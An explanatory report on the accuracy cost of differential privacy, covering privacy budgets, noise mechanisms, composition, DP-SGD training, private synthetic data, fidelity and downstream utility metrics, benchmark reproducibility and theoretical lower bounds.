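# How much accuracy strong differential privacy costs in synthetic data and machine learning

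## What is a privacy budget, and why does it cost accuracy?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for procedures that release information computed from personal data. A procedure is differentially private if its output would be almost as likely without any one person's record as with it. Procedures meet this standard by adding random noise. The US Census Bureau used DP for the 2020 census, and technology companies use it for browser statistics and for training language models. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 founding paper, describes a trusted server that holds a database, computes the true answer to a question, adds noise from a carefully chosen distribution and returns only the noisy result. Later methods build on this scheme, and the noise they add makes results less accurate.

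### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. The literature calls them neighbours. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. When δ is zero (pure DP), adding or removing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so a smaller ε is stricter. A budget of about 1 or below is strict, and one above 1 and up to about 10 is moderate. These cut-offs match common usage. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, calls a guarantee under 1 strong and a value below 10 reasonable, though which values are defensible in practice depends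 on more than the formula.

The definition includes a slack term, δ (delta), because some useful kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, exceed the e^ε ratio in the far tails, where outputs are very improbable. δ has to be small because at δ = 1/n, for a dataset of n people, the definition would allow a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's full record. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore suggest values a little below 1/n.

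A stated ε means little without the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one record. In a table, it is usually a row. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, assume that each person contributes one sequence of text and protect that sequence. The choice of unit matters most when people appear more than once. If a bank's customer types the same account number into twenty conversations with a chatbot, and each conversation is a record with a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all twenty together weakens to ε = 20, which is close to no guarantee. Treating everything from one user as a single record makes ε = 1 cover all twenty conversations, but it requires more noise because a user can change the result more than a single conversation can. If the record is a whole hospital, the dataset may hold only a few hundred records, while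 Ponomareva and colleagues put the practical minimum for privately fine-tuning a language model in the tens of thousands.

The definition of neighbouring datasets also varies. Under the add-or-remove convention, the default in this report, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, the two datasets have the same size and differ in one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under add-or-remove may have an ε as high as 2 under replace-one. The ε values in two papers can therefore differ by a factor of two because of the convention alone.

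### What an attacker can learn

The ratio in the definition translates into a limit on belief. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, consider an attacker who knows every record in the data except one, knows everything about the target too, and wonders only whether the target is in the dataset. If the attacker starts with probability p, then under pure DP the probability after seeing the output is at most

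p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε)

An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 52.5% sure at ε = 0.1, 73% sure at ε = 1, and 99.97% sure at ε = 8. For one who starts out 1% sure, the limits are 1.1%, 2.7% and 97%. So under a strict budget even this very well-informed attacker remains uncertain, while at ε = 8 the formula alone rules out very little. Real attackers may learn far less than these limits allow.

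In an example from Kazan and colleagues, employees answer yes or no to whether they feel supported by their manager, who receives noisy totals with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^-7. In the worst case, the manager knows that everyone else said yes and gives even odds that the last employee said no. After seeing the totals, the manager will put the probability that this employee said no between 47.5% and 52.5%, with at least 99% certainty. The certainty falls short of 100% because δ is above zero. The limit holds with high probability only at a slightly larger ε, so δ is not exactly the chance that the limit fails. Failures seem to be very rare with Gaussian noise. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, simulated them under replace-one and found a rate several orders of magnitude below the theoretical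 maximum.

ε can also be read as a limit on how well an attacker can test whether a record is in the data. At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate has at most a 2.7% chance of detecting a record that is present. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) applies this reading to the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10^-10. Taken at face value, that guarantee barely restricts an attacker. But the Bureau had converted it from a more detailed guarantee, which at a 1% false-alarm rate is as restrictive as a pure ε of about 4.25. The reported ε for a procedure that uses Gaussian noise can therefore make it look much less private than it is.

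### Noise on a single count

The amount of noise needed for a given ε depends on sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. For a count, such as the number of patients with diabetes, the sensitivity is 1. The standard method, given in Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy*, is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails on both sides. For a count, the probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e^ε with each unit of distance from zero. Adding or removing a person changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the density of any published value by at most a factor of e^ε, as pure DP requires.

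The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. An error of 14 is negligible on a count of 100,000, at about one part in 7,000, but it makes a count of 30 unreliable. With noise at that level, the published figure would be off by 15 or more over a fifth of the time, and it would be negative about one time in forty.

That calculation doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A count of 30 gets as much noise as a count of 100,000, so a strict budget causes the largest relative errors in small datasets and in small groups within large ones.

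### Dividing the budget

Few people want only a single count. Each further release from the same data reveals a little more, and the rules for adding up the losses are called composition. Composition also explains the word "budget". *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares the total to a sum of money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, so making one part more accurate leaves less for the others.

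The simplest rule is to add the ε values of all releases, so a hundred counts released at ε = 0.01 each have a total ε of 1. With Laplace noise, the noise in each count then has a standard deviation of 141.

Privacy loss accumulates more slowly over many releases with Gaussian noise. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, measure this loss with a different quantity, ρ (rho). For a count with noise of standard deviation σ, ρ = 1/(2σ²). The ρ values of successive releases add up, and you convert the total back to ε with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Setting ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5 gives ρ ≈ 0.021 and σ ≈ 4.9 for one count. With a hundred counts, each gets a hundredth of that ρ, but because ρ depends on σ², the noise on each count grows only tenfold, to about 49.

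The table gives the standard deviation of the noise on each count at a total ε of 1, when one person's record can affect every count.

| Number of counts | Laplace, ε split evenly | Gaussian, δ = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 100 | 141 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 155 |

Laplace noise is better for a single count, and Gaussian noise is better for more than about a dozen. Every figure is roughly ten times larger at ε = 0.1. The counts don't need to split ε when they cover separate groups, such as residents by district, because each person affects only one count and every count can use the full ε.

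Some of the noise is added only because the mathematical bounds are loose. Bun and Steinke's conversion slightly overestimates the privacy loss. By the exact formula for Gaussian noise, which Terada and colleagues set out, noise of 3.7 is enough for one count and 37 for each of a hundred, a quarter less for the same guarantee. Tighter bounds also allow more queries. Kazan and colleagues consider repeated queries at ε = 0.05 each and an attacker whose belief starts at 50%. If the ε values are simply added, the upper limit on that belief passes 80% after 28 queries. Under a tighter theorem called advanced composition, it does so after 51 queries, and under the optimal rule, after 96.

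The total privacy loss grows with each release, even with good accounting. In another of their examples, a company publishes statistics about its subscribers every day with ρ = 0.01, equivalent to noise of about 7 on a single count. The ceiling on the same attacker's belief reaches 83% after a week and 96% after a month.

Any computation on the output of a DP procedure keeps the same ε and δ, as long as it does not go back to the original data. This property is called post-processing, and it means an agency can round its noisy counts, remove negative values or fit a model to them without using any more of the privacy budget.

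### Training a model privately

Machine learning raises the same problem on a larger scale, since training uses the data thousands of times. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) presents DP-SGD, an algorithm that adds noise during training rather than to the finished model. Nobody has a useful general bound on how far one example can shift the final parameters, and noise sized for the worst case would wreck the model. DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, in which each step uses the gradient to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples. A DP-SGD run goes as follows.

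1. Sample a batch. Include each of the N training examples at random with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch, and clip it: if its length exceeds a fixed limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Sum the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Update the parameters by a small step against this noisy average.
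5. Repeat for T steps, with a "privacy accountant" (a running calculation) tracking the total ε at the chosen δ.

Clipping makes the guarantee possible because gradients have no natural maximum size, and without a limit one unusual example could change the sum by any amount. Clipping sets the sensitivity of the sum to C, so step 3 is the Gaussian mechanism with noise multiplier σ. The guarantee holds against an attacker who can read all the parameters of the final model and of every intermediate version.

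Random sampling also reduces privacy loss, because an example that stays out of most batches leaks less. Each step's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to q, the fraction of the data in each batch. Abadi and colleagues proved that the total ε over T steps then grows with q√T. Keeping ε fixed over four times as many steps therefore requires about twice the noise, as does halving ε over the same number of steps. For a run with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10^-5, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, while their privacy accountant gave 1.26 for the same training and noise.

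Accuracy depends on the noise left after dividing by L, which McKenna and colleagues call the noise-batch ratio. Bigger batches reduce this noise but require more computation, and both the clipping and the remaining noise still distort what the model learns.

### Synthetic data and the two routes

Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to imitate real ones. For tables, *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as producing a dataset similar to the original, and measures similarity either by a distance between the two or by performance on a task such as training a classifier. Synthetic records can still reveal private data, because generative models can memorise their training examples and reproduce them nearly word for word. The program that generates the data therefore has to satisfy DP itself.

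One way to get a private result is to release private synthetic data. For a table, the program typically measures a set of marginals (tables of counts over a few attributes, such as age by income), adds noise to them, fits a statistical model to the noisy counts and draws new rows from it. Only choosing the marginals and counting use the real records; the rest is post-processing. The noise can be larger than the counts. Chen and colleagues mention a loan dataset in which some attributes have more than 100,000 distinct values. If a table had a million rows, a count for each value of such an attribute would average ten, and if that marginal were one of a hundred sharing a budget of ε = 1, the noise on each count would be 49. For images and text, developers often train a generative model with DP-SGD and then sample from it. They can draw as many samples as they like, and the privacy guarantee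 from that one training run covers them all.

The other option is to train the desired model, such as a classifier, on the real data with DP-SGD and release it. All the budget then goes to a single task, but training a second model on the same data requires more budget, and engineers can't freely look through the records to diagnose problems. With synthetic data, they can inspect, label and filter the records and train any number of ordinary models on them without increasing ε. Ponomareva and colleagues nonetheless consider a useful private dataset harder to produce than a private model, because it has to preserve patterns for analyses that nobody has thought of yet.

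## How is the loss of utility measured?

The loss of utility, or utility gap, is the difference between the private result's score and the non-private baseline, which is the score for the same task with real data and no privacy noise. The size of the gap depends heavily on which score researchers choose, what they compare it with and how many times they repeat the experiment.

Most scores measure either fidelity or downstream accuracy. Fidelity is how closely the distribution of the synthetic data matches that of the real data. Downstream accuracy is how well a model trained on the synthetic data performs on unseen real data. When the private product is a model rather than a dataset, researchers test the model on held-out data.

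### Fidelity of tables

The most common fidelity score for tables is total variation distance (TVD). Take a marginal, convert the real and synthetic counts into shares p_i and q_i, and compute

TVD = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

The result is the fraction of synthetic rows that would have to move to another cell to reproduce the real shares. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) gives example counts for a marginal of sex by race, with 117 real people and 113 synthetic ones.

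| Cell | Real | Synthetic | Real share | Synthetic share | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, White | 24 | 22 | 20.5% | 19.5% | −1.0 |
| Female, White | 33 | 35 | 28.2% | 31.0% | +2.8 |
| Male, Black | 13 | 10 | 11.1% | 8.8% | −2.3 |
| Female, Black | 47 | 46 | 40.2% | 40.7% | +0.5 |

The absolute differences add up to 6.6 percentage points. The total variation distance (TVD) is half of that, or 0.033, which means that about one synthetic row in thirty is in the wrong cell. Benchmarks repeat this calculation for every pair of attributes and combine the results. Chen and colleagues compare the synthetic data with held-out test rows, because a synthesizer (a program that generates synthetic tables) could score well on its training rows by copying them.

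A low TVD can hide a large change in a small group. Black men lost a fifth of their share in this example. Hellinger distance gives such changes more weight because it compares square roots:

H = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² )

It is 0.032 here, almost the same as the TVD. However, Black men account for over 60% of the sum under the root, compared with only a third of the TVD. Jensen–Shannon distance, a related score, compares each distribution with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2. It is the square root of ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions.

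All three formulas treat cells as unrelated categories, so adding one year to everyone's age can produce the same measured loss as adding forty. In *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms*, Du and Li (2025) therefore prefer Wasserstein distance, which for numerical attributes takes into account how far values have to move for the two distributions to match.

Two-way marginals also can't show patterns that appear only when three attributes are considered together. Suppose a table has three yes/no columns, and the third is "yes" exactly when the first two differ. If the first two are independent coin flips, every pair of columns looks like independent coin flips too. A synthesizer that filled all three columns at random would get a perfect TVD on every pair but lose the pattern.

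Three-way query error can detect this. A query sets a condition on each of three attributes, such as women aged 30 to 45 with a degree, and returns the share q_r of rows that match. The score is the average difference over a set R of queries:

Query error = E_{r∈R} |q_r(D_syn) − q_r(D_test)|

Du and Li use 1,000 random queries. Since the error is absolute, rare combinations barely affect it. If a group makes up 0.5% of the real rows and is missing from the synthetic ones, the query for that group is off by only 0.005. Some synthesizers also have low query error but poor downstream accuracy. In *HeteroFedSyn* (2026), a study of tables split among several data holders, better query and marginal scores did not always lead to better machine learning performance, probably because classifiers also depend on correlations among more than two attributes.

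### Fidelity of images and text

The standard score for images is Fréchet inception distance (FID). Researchers pass the real and synthetic images through Inception, a network that learned to classify everyday photographs, and record its internal features for each image. They then compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each set:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_s‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_s − 2(Σ_r Σ_s)^{1/2})

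A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better, and there is no upper limit. FID compares images using features learned from everyday photographs, which may suit medical scans badly, and it does not measure whether synthetic images have the right labels. It also depends on which real images are used for the comparison. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, measured the FID between computer-generated patterns and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The FID was 108 with the training images and 159 with the test images, though both come from the same collection. FID values from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

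For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts real text that it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To score synthetic text, researchers can train a model on it and compute that model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it is comparable only between models that divide text the same way. A model with low perplexity can also still get facts wrong.

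Measures of distributional similarity compare the texts themselves. A language model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers measure how far apart the real and synthetic embeddings are. They can apply the Fréchet formula again or use MAUVE, which groups the embeddings into clusters and compares the shares of real and synthetic documents in each. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. These scores detect missing topics and repetitive style well, but they can miss a wrong drug dose in a clinical note, because the note may have almost the same embedding as a correct one.

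### Downstream accuracy

Researchers can measure the loss of utility for any kind of data by training on synthetic data and testing on real data. They train one model on the real training set and another on the synthetic set, then test both on the same held-out real records. The utility gap is the difference between the two models' scores.

The result depends on the model. Chen and colleagues average over four strong classifiers, because weak ones fit any data poorly and can't show which synthetic data are better. Their score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). Du and Li use eight models and average the relative loss,

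(A_real − A_syn) / A_real

where A is the score on the held-out records. A fall from 80% to 72% is a loss of 8 points by subtraction and 10% by this formula. Papers use both. *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals* (2026), for instance, reports a relative "accuracy drop".

A good downstream score shows only that the data work for predicting one column. *SynQP* (2026) compares several synthesizers without privacy noise. A Gaussian copula, which is a simple statistical model, and TVAE, a neural network, both scored 0.99 for machine-learning utility. But the average Hellinger distance from the real data was 0.06 for the copula and 0.34 for TVAE, so the TVAE data would be far worse for an analyst counting how many people fall into each category.

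### Ceilings and floors

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the best and worst plausible values. In Adult, a US census table that appears in most benchmarks, about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, so always guessing "low income" is right about 76% of the time. If a classifier scores 87% after training on real data and 80% after training on synthetic data, the switch to synthetic data has lost 7 of the 11 points gained over guessing. In CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, always guessing the same class is right 10% of the time.

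Fidelity scores also need a ceiling and a floor for comparison. Du and Li set the ceiling by splitting the real data in two and scoring one half against the other. For the floor, they build a table that reproduces each column separately but ignores the relationships between columns. In the sex-by-race example, independent columns would give a TVD of 0.10, so the synthetic table's 0.033 is about a third of the way from a perfect score of 0 to the floor.

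On Adult, Du and Li's Wasserstein score, where lower is better, is 0.020 at the ceiling and 0.213 at the floor. PGM, a synthesizer that fits a graphical model to noisy marginals, scored 0.198 at ε = 1, hardly better than ignoring all relationships. It still scored 0.186 without any noise, so most of the shortfall came from the method and how Du and Li set it up.

### Choices that change the reported cost

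That result shows how much the measured loss depends on the baseline. With privacy noise, PGM scored 0.012 below its own noiseless version but 0.178 below real data. *SynQP* reports a more extreme case. Adding DP raised the average Hellinger distance from 0.06 to 0.24 for the Gaussian copula and from 0.18 to 0.27 for CTGAN, another neural synthesizer. TVAE stayed at 0.34, so it showed no loss relative to its own non-private version, even though its private data were the worst of the three.

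A weak baseline can also make the loss of accuracy in trained models look smaller than it is. Bao and Bindschaedler trained a small network on CIFAR-10 without privacy and got an average accuracy of 77.6%, while their best private version of that network reached 79.8% at ε = 8. The private version scored higher because it used techniques for raising accuracy, not because it was private. Well-tuned ordinary training takes similar networks to about 95%.

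Tuning can also make the loss of utility look smaller. Researchers usually try many learning rates, batch sizes and clipping limits and publish the best result. Every trial uses the private data, so choosing the best one leaks information, but the stated ε typically covers only the final run. Bao and Bindschaedler examined 11 papers on private training and found that none had counted tuning toward the privacy budget and only two had used a separate validation set. Special selection algorithms that release only the best result can limit the total ε to a small multiple of one run's ε, instead of multiplying it by the number of trials. Even that increase would be significant under a strict budget.

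By tuning one non-private synthesizer, Du and Li improved its fidelity by 13% and its utility by at least 11%. They also tuned the private synthesizers by comparing their output with real data. A deployed system would have to count that step against its privacy budget or do it on public data.

Preparing the data can also leak information that ε does not cover. Many table synthesizers need numbers sorted into bins. If the bin edges come from the smallest and largest real values, the output may reveal the highest income in the table, whatever the ε. Equal-width bins over a publicly known range avoid this but work poorly on skewed data. Chen and colleagues also describe PrivTree, which uses part of the privacy budget to split a range more finely where there are many records. For categories, they take noisy counts and merge any that fall below three standard deviations of the noise or a fixed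 share of the table, whichever is larger. If the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 49, categories with fewer than about 147 people would tend to be merged into a single "rare" category. They still assume that the list of possible values is public, which is reasonable for a census but less so for a hospital's free-form diagnosis codes.

Binning can change which method looks best. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025), a study of neural synthesizers, attributes some apparent wins for two neural methods to the coarse bins used by the marginal-based methods they were compared with.

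The dataset matters at least as much. At ε = 1, the network that Bao and Bindschaedler trained from scratch lost 2.4 points of accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 35 points on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested only on MNIST could conclude that strict privacy barely reduces accuracy.

Results with the same ε also aren't comparable if their units of privacy differ, so a chart of accuracy against ε shouldn't mix record-level and user-level guarantees. The software for *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) can clear old runs for a given dataset and unit before starting new ones, so that its averages don't mix incompatible settings.

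### Variation between runs

Model training already involves a lot of randomness, and DP adds more. Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same model on CIFAR-10 with 500 different random seeds at each privacy level, both from scratch and by fine-tuning a network pretrained on public images.

| Training | ε | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
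| From scratch | No privacy | 77.6% | 0.68 | 3.6 |
| From scratch | 8 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| From scratch | 1 | 42.5% | 0.81 | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuning | No privacy | 98.3% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 97.8% | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.23 | 1.2 |

The spread between random seeds is wide enough to create false discoveries. In one simulation, a dishonest researcher fine-tunes a model ten times, presents the best three runs as a "new method" and compares them with three random runs of the same model. Many papers claim an improvement if the new mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the old mean plus its own. By that rule, the fake method counted as an improvement in 402 of 1,000 simulations at ε = 0.5 and in 345 without privacy. A paired t-test wrongly found an improvement in 191 simulations at ε = 0.5 and in 141 without privacy, when about 50 would be expected with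 honestly chosen seeds.

Choosing a good seed also violates DP. The seed determines the noise, so an attacker who knows how the researcher chose it knows something about the noise, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Training settings can affect accuracy more than the random seed does. At ε = 1, the same type of network averaged 42% accuracy in the seed experiment and 53% in the paper's main comparisons. That difference is larger than the one between the best and worst of 500 seeds.

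For synthetic data, the measured variation depends on which step researchers repeat. Datasets drawn from one fitted generator vary very little, because the privacy noise is already fixed. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) reports fidelity scores between 0.0274 and 0.0287 for ten such datasets and notes that this range leaves out the effect of refitting the generator. The margins of error in Du and Li's tables also seem to come from testing a trained generator ten times, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

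*A Comparative Study of Fidelity Metric Variability in Synthetic Tabular Data* (Ullah, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, measured how much fidelity metrics vary between runs. Ullah ran each synthesizer 100 times per setting on three public tables, with samples of 500, 5,000 and 10,000 rows. The two private methods were AIM, which repeatedly picks the marginals most worth measuring, and PrivBayes, which builds a network of dependencies between columns. At ε = 1, the Hellinger distance for the education column of Adult was as follows (mean ± standard deviation):

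| Rows | AIM | PrivBayes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.349 ± 0.124 | 0.331 ± 0.117 |
| 5,000 | 0.057 ± 0.014 | 0.193 ± 0.142 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 ± 0.010 | 0.074 ± 0.048 |

With 500 rows, five runs are too few to tell which method is better, because the difference between the means is much smaller than the run-to-run spread. With 10,000 rows, AIM is clearly better. A looser privacy budget helps small samples in the same way. For AIM with 500 rows, the Jensen–Shannon distance for education fell from 0.377 ± 0.131 at ε = 1 to 0.120 ± 0.031 at ε = 5. The gains from ε = 5 to ε = 10 were less consistent.

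Some of the spread comes from sources other than privacy noise. Ullah drew a new sample of real rows for every run, which adds variation, and some non-private methods varied as much as the private ones. On Adult, the average standard deviation in Hellinger distance was 0.023 for AIM, 0.066 for PrivBayes, 0.020 for the non-private CTGAN and 0.006 for the Gaussian copula. The comparison is rough because the private methods received binned data and the others did not. Some of the bins were also based on quantiles of the real data, which the stated ε does not account for.

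Results can vary little and still be poor. On a table of heart patients at ε = 10, PrivBayes's distance for cholesterol rose from 0.048 to 0.098 as the sample grew from 500 to 10,000 rows, while its standard deviation fell from 0.026 to 0.006. Ullah scored only single columns, so the thesis doesn't show how much the relationships between columns vary.

Published benchmarks also contain unstable results. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* lists query errors for a synthesizer called DP-MERF of 0.037 at ε = 0.5 and 0.192 at ε = 1 on the same dataset. Privacy noise can't explain this fivefold increase, because a higher ε requires less noise.

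### Rerunning published methods

Bao and Bindschaedler reran 11 methods for private image classification, each from a paper that claimed a new best result. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings. When they changed the dataset, the network or the privacy budget, seven of the methods, by their count, still delivered the claimed improvements.

| Method | Held up? | Result |
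|---|---|---|
| Large batches with more noise | Yes | Later work adopted it, and it became their default |
| Reordering layers | Yes | 71.7% to 74.1% at ε = 8 |
| Averaging gradients over altered copies of each image | Yes | 71.7% to 77.8% at ε = 8 |
| Blending those copies (DP-Mix) | Yes | 71.7% to 78.5% at ε = 8 |
| Hand-crafted image features | Yes | Beat altered copies at ε = 1 (60.9% to 56.8%), lost at ε = 8 (72.4% to 78.7%) |
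| Pretraining on computer-generated patterns | Yes | 72.5% at ε = 1; satellite photos gave 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small subset of weights | Yes | No better than tuning the last layer on three new datasets |
| Extra normalisation layer | No | Gained 1 point alone, lost 1 when combined with reordered layers |
| Mixed ghost clipping | No | 95.1%, against 97.3% with ordinary clipping, on one network |
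| Automatic clipping | No | 98.14%, against 98.15% with ordinary clipping, on MNIST |
| Fine-tuning the first and last layers | No | Similar to or worse than tuning the last layer alone |

The count of seven successes may be too high. It includes fine-tuning a subset of weights, but that method's advantage was well within chance in the paper's own statistical test (p = 0.67). The check of DP-Mix was not independent, because the method comes from an earlier paper by Bao. The 97.3% accuracy for ordinary clipping also happened to be the best published result for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. It came from a strong pretrained network and some adjusted settings, with no new method.

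The failures are also inconclusive. Most comparisons used three runs per method because private training from scratch took about 8.5 times as long as ordinary training. By the rule of thumb the paper cites, three runs can reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. Confirming a difference as small as the one for automatic clipping would take about 330 runs.

The gains shrank as the privacy budget became stricter. Averaging over altered copies added 6.1 points at ε = 8, 3.3 at ε = 1, 2.0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.2 at ε = 0.1. The gain at ε = 0.1 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was over a point. Reordering layers added 2.4 points at ε = 8 and 0.4 at ε = 0.1.

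## How large must the loss be in theory?

Better methods and more careful tuning could remove some of the losses in published benchmarks, and lower bounds identify the part that would remain. A lower bound is a theorem that every procedure with a given ε has at least a certain error on at least one dataset. These theorems usually omit constant factors and often logarithms, so they show how the loss grows with the number of people n, the number of attributes d and 1/ε, but only roughly how large it is.

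### A single number

Any private estimate of one share, such as the share of patients with diabetes, has an error of order 1/(εn) on some dataset. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε, so changing k records multiplies it by at most e^(kε). Suppose 1/ε patients switch from healthy to diabetic. The true share rises by 1/(εn), but the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. For the estimate to be almost always accurate on both datasets, some of these probabilities would have to change much more. On at least one of the two datasets, the error must therefore be 1/(2εn) or more at least 27% of the time. At ε = 0.1, that is an error of five patients.

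The Laplace mechanism's error is within a constant factor of this limit, and the limit is low compared with sampling error (the error from observing n people instead of the whole population). For a share near one half, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Laplace noise has a smaller standard deviation than this when the sample has more than 8/ε² people, which is 8 people at ε = 1 and 800 at ε = 0.1.

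Average income is harder to estimate privately because one very rich person can shift it by any amount, so a private procedure has to cap the incomes. Lowering the cap reduces the noise required but distorts the average more. *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2026) gives the best possible compromise under pure DP when the only known limit is on the k-th moment, the average of the k-th power. For a single average, the error is of order (1/(εn))^(1−1/k), relative to the typical size of the data. With a million people, ε = 1 and a limit on the average square (k = 2), the error is about 0.001, compared with 0.000001 for a share. Sampling error is also about 0.001, but at ε = 0.1 the privacy error is three times as large.

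### Many averages at once

A table with d yes/no columns has d column averages. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) prove in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* that the typical error in each average is at least of order √d/(εn) when δ is well below 1/n, and at least of order d/(εn) under pure DP. The errors from Gaussian and Laplace noise grow at these respective rates, so no other kind of noise would improve on either rate.

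The √d comes from *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013). The paper gave the first proof that (ε, δ)-DP requires more data than accuracy alone does. Estimating all d averages to within 1/3 takes data from about √d people with privacy and about log d without it. For a million columns, that is roughly 1,000 people versus 14, ignoring constant factors.

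The argument uses a technique for tracing pirated films. A film distributor hides a different string of d bits, called a fingerprint, in each customer's copy. Some customers may combine their copies into a pirated one, but wherever all their fingerprints have the same bit, the pirated copy has it too. With well-designed fingerprints, the distributor can trace the pirated copy to at least one culprit and almost never accuses an innocent customer.

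Now let the fingerprints be the rows of a table, and suppose a private procedure publishes every column's average to within 1/3. If every row has the same bit in a column, the published average rounds to that bit. The rounded averages therefore qualify as a pirated copy, and the tracing method names someone in the table. If we replace that person's row, DP requires the method to keep naming them almost as often. But they are now an innocent customer, whom the method almost never names, so the procedure can't be private. The best fingerprints need about n² bits for n customers, so the contradiction arises once d exceeds about n², or equivalently once n falls below about √d.

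Newer proofs replace the tracing with a score. *On the Curse of Dimensionality in Private Sparse Covariance Estimation and PCA* (2026) describes a version that scores each record by its correlation with the published output, and compares this with its correlation with an output computed without that record. When the output is d averages, accuracy requires the scores of the n records to add up to about d. The score of someone outside the data varies around zero by about √d, and privacy limits the score of someone in the data to about ε√d higher on average. So nε√d must be at least about d, which means n must be at least about √d/ε.

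*Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails* (2026) applies the same method to Gaussian data when the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's records. If each user contributes m records, the minimum error is √m times the minimum for protecting single records. For the bank customers with twenty conversations each, the minimum error is about 4.5 times as large.

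More detailed statistics require data from more people. Bun and colleagues prove that estimating all k-way marginals of d attributes to within α requires at least about k√d/α² people. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many people, compared with twice as many for plain averages.

### Training a model

Bassily and colleagues use the limit on averages to derive one for machine learning. They study convex problems, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. They also assume that a small change in the d parameters changes each person's loss only slightly, and that the parameters stay inside a ball of fixed size. In the worst case, the excess risk (the private model's average loss minus the lowest possible average loss) is at least of order √d/(εn), or d/(εn) under pure DP.

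The hard case is a linear loss, for which the best parameters point in the same direction as the average of the data. If a private model's loss were too low, rescaling its parameters would give a private estimate of the average that is more accurate than the fingerprinting argument allows. A noisy version of stochastic gradient descent, close to DP-SGD, matches the (ε, δ) limit up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm could gain little for convex problems in general.

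With 100,000 people and 10,000 parameters, √d/(εn) is 0.001 at ε = 1 and 0.01 at ε = 0.1, on a scale where one person's loss varies by at most about 1. Even without privacy, learning from a sample adds about 1/√n to the loss, which is 0.003 here. The loss from privacy is larger than this when d exceeds ε²n. At ε = 1, that means more parameters than people, and at ε = 0.1, more than one parameter for every hundred people.

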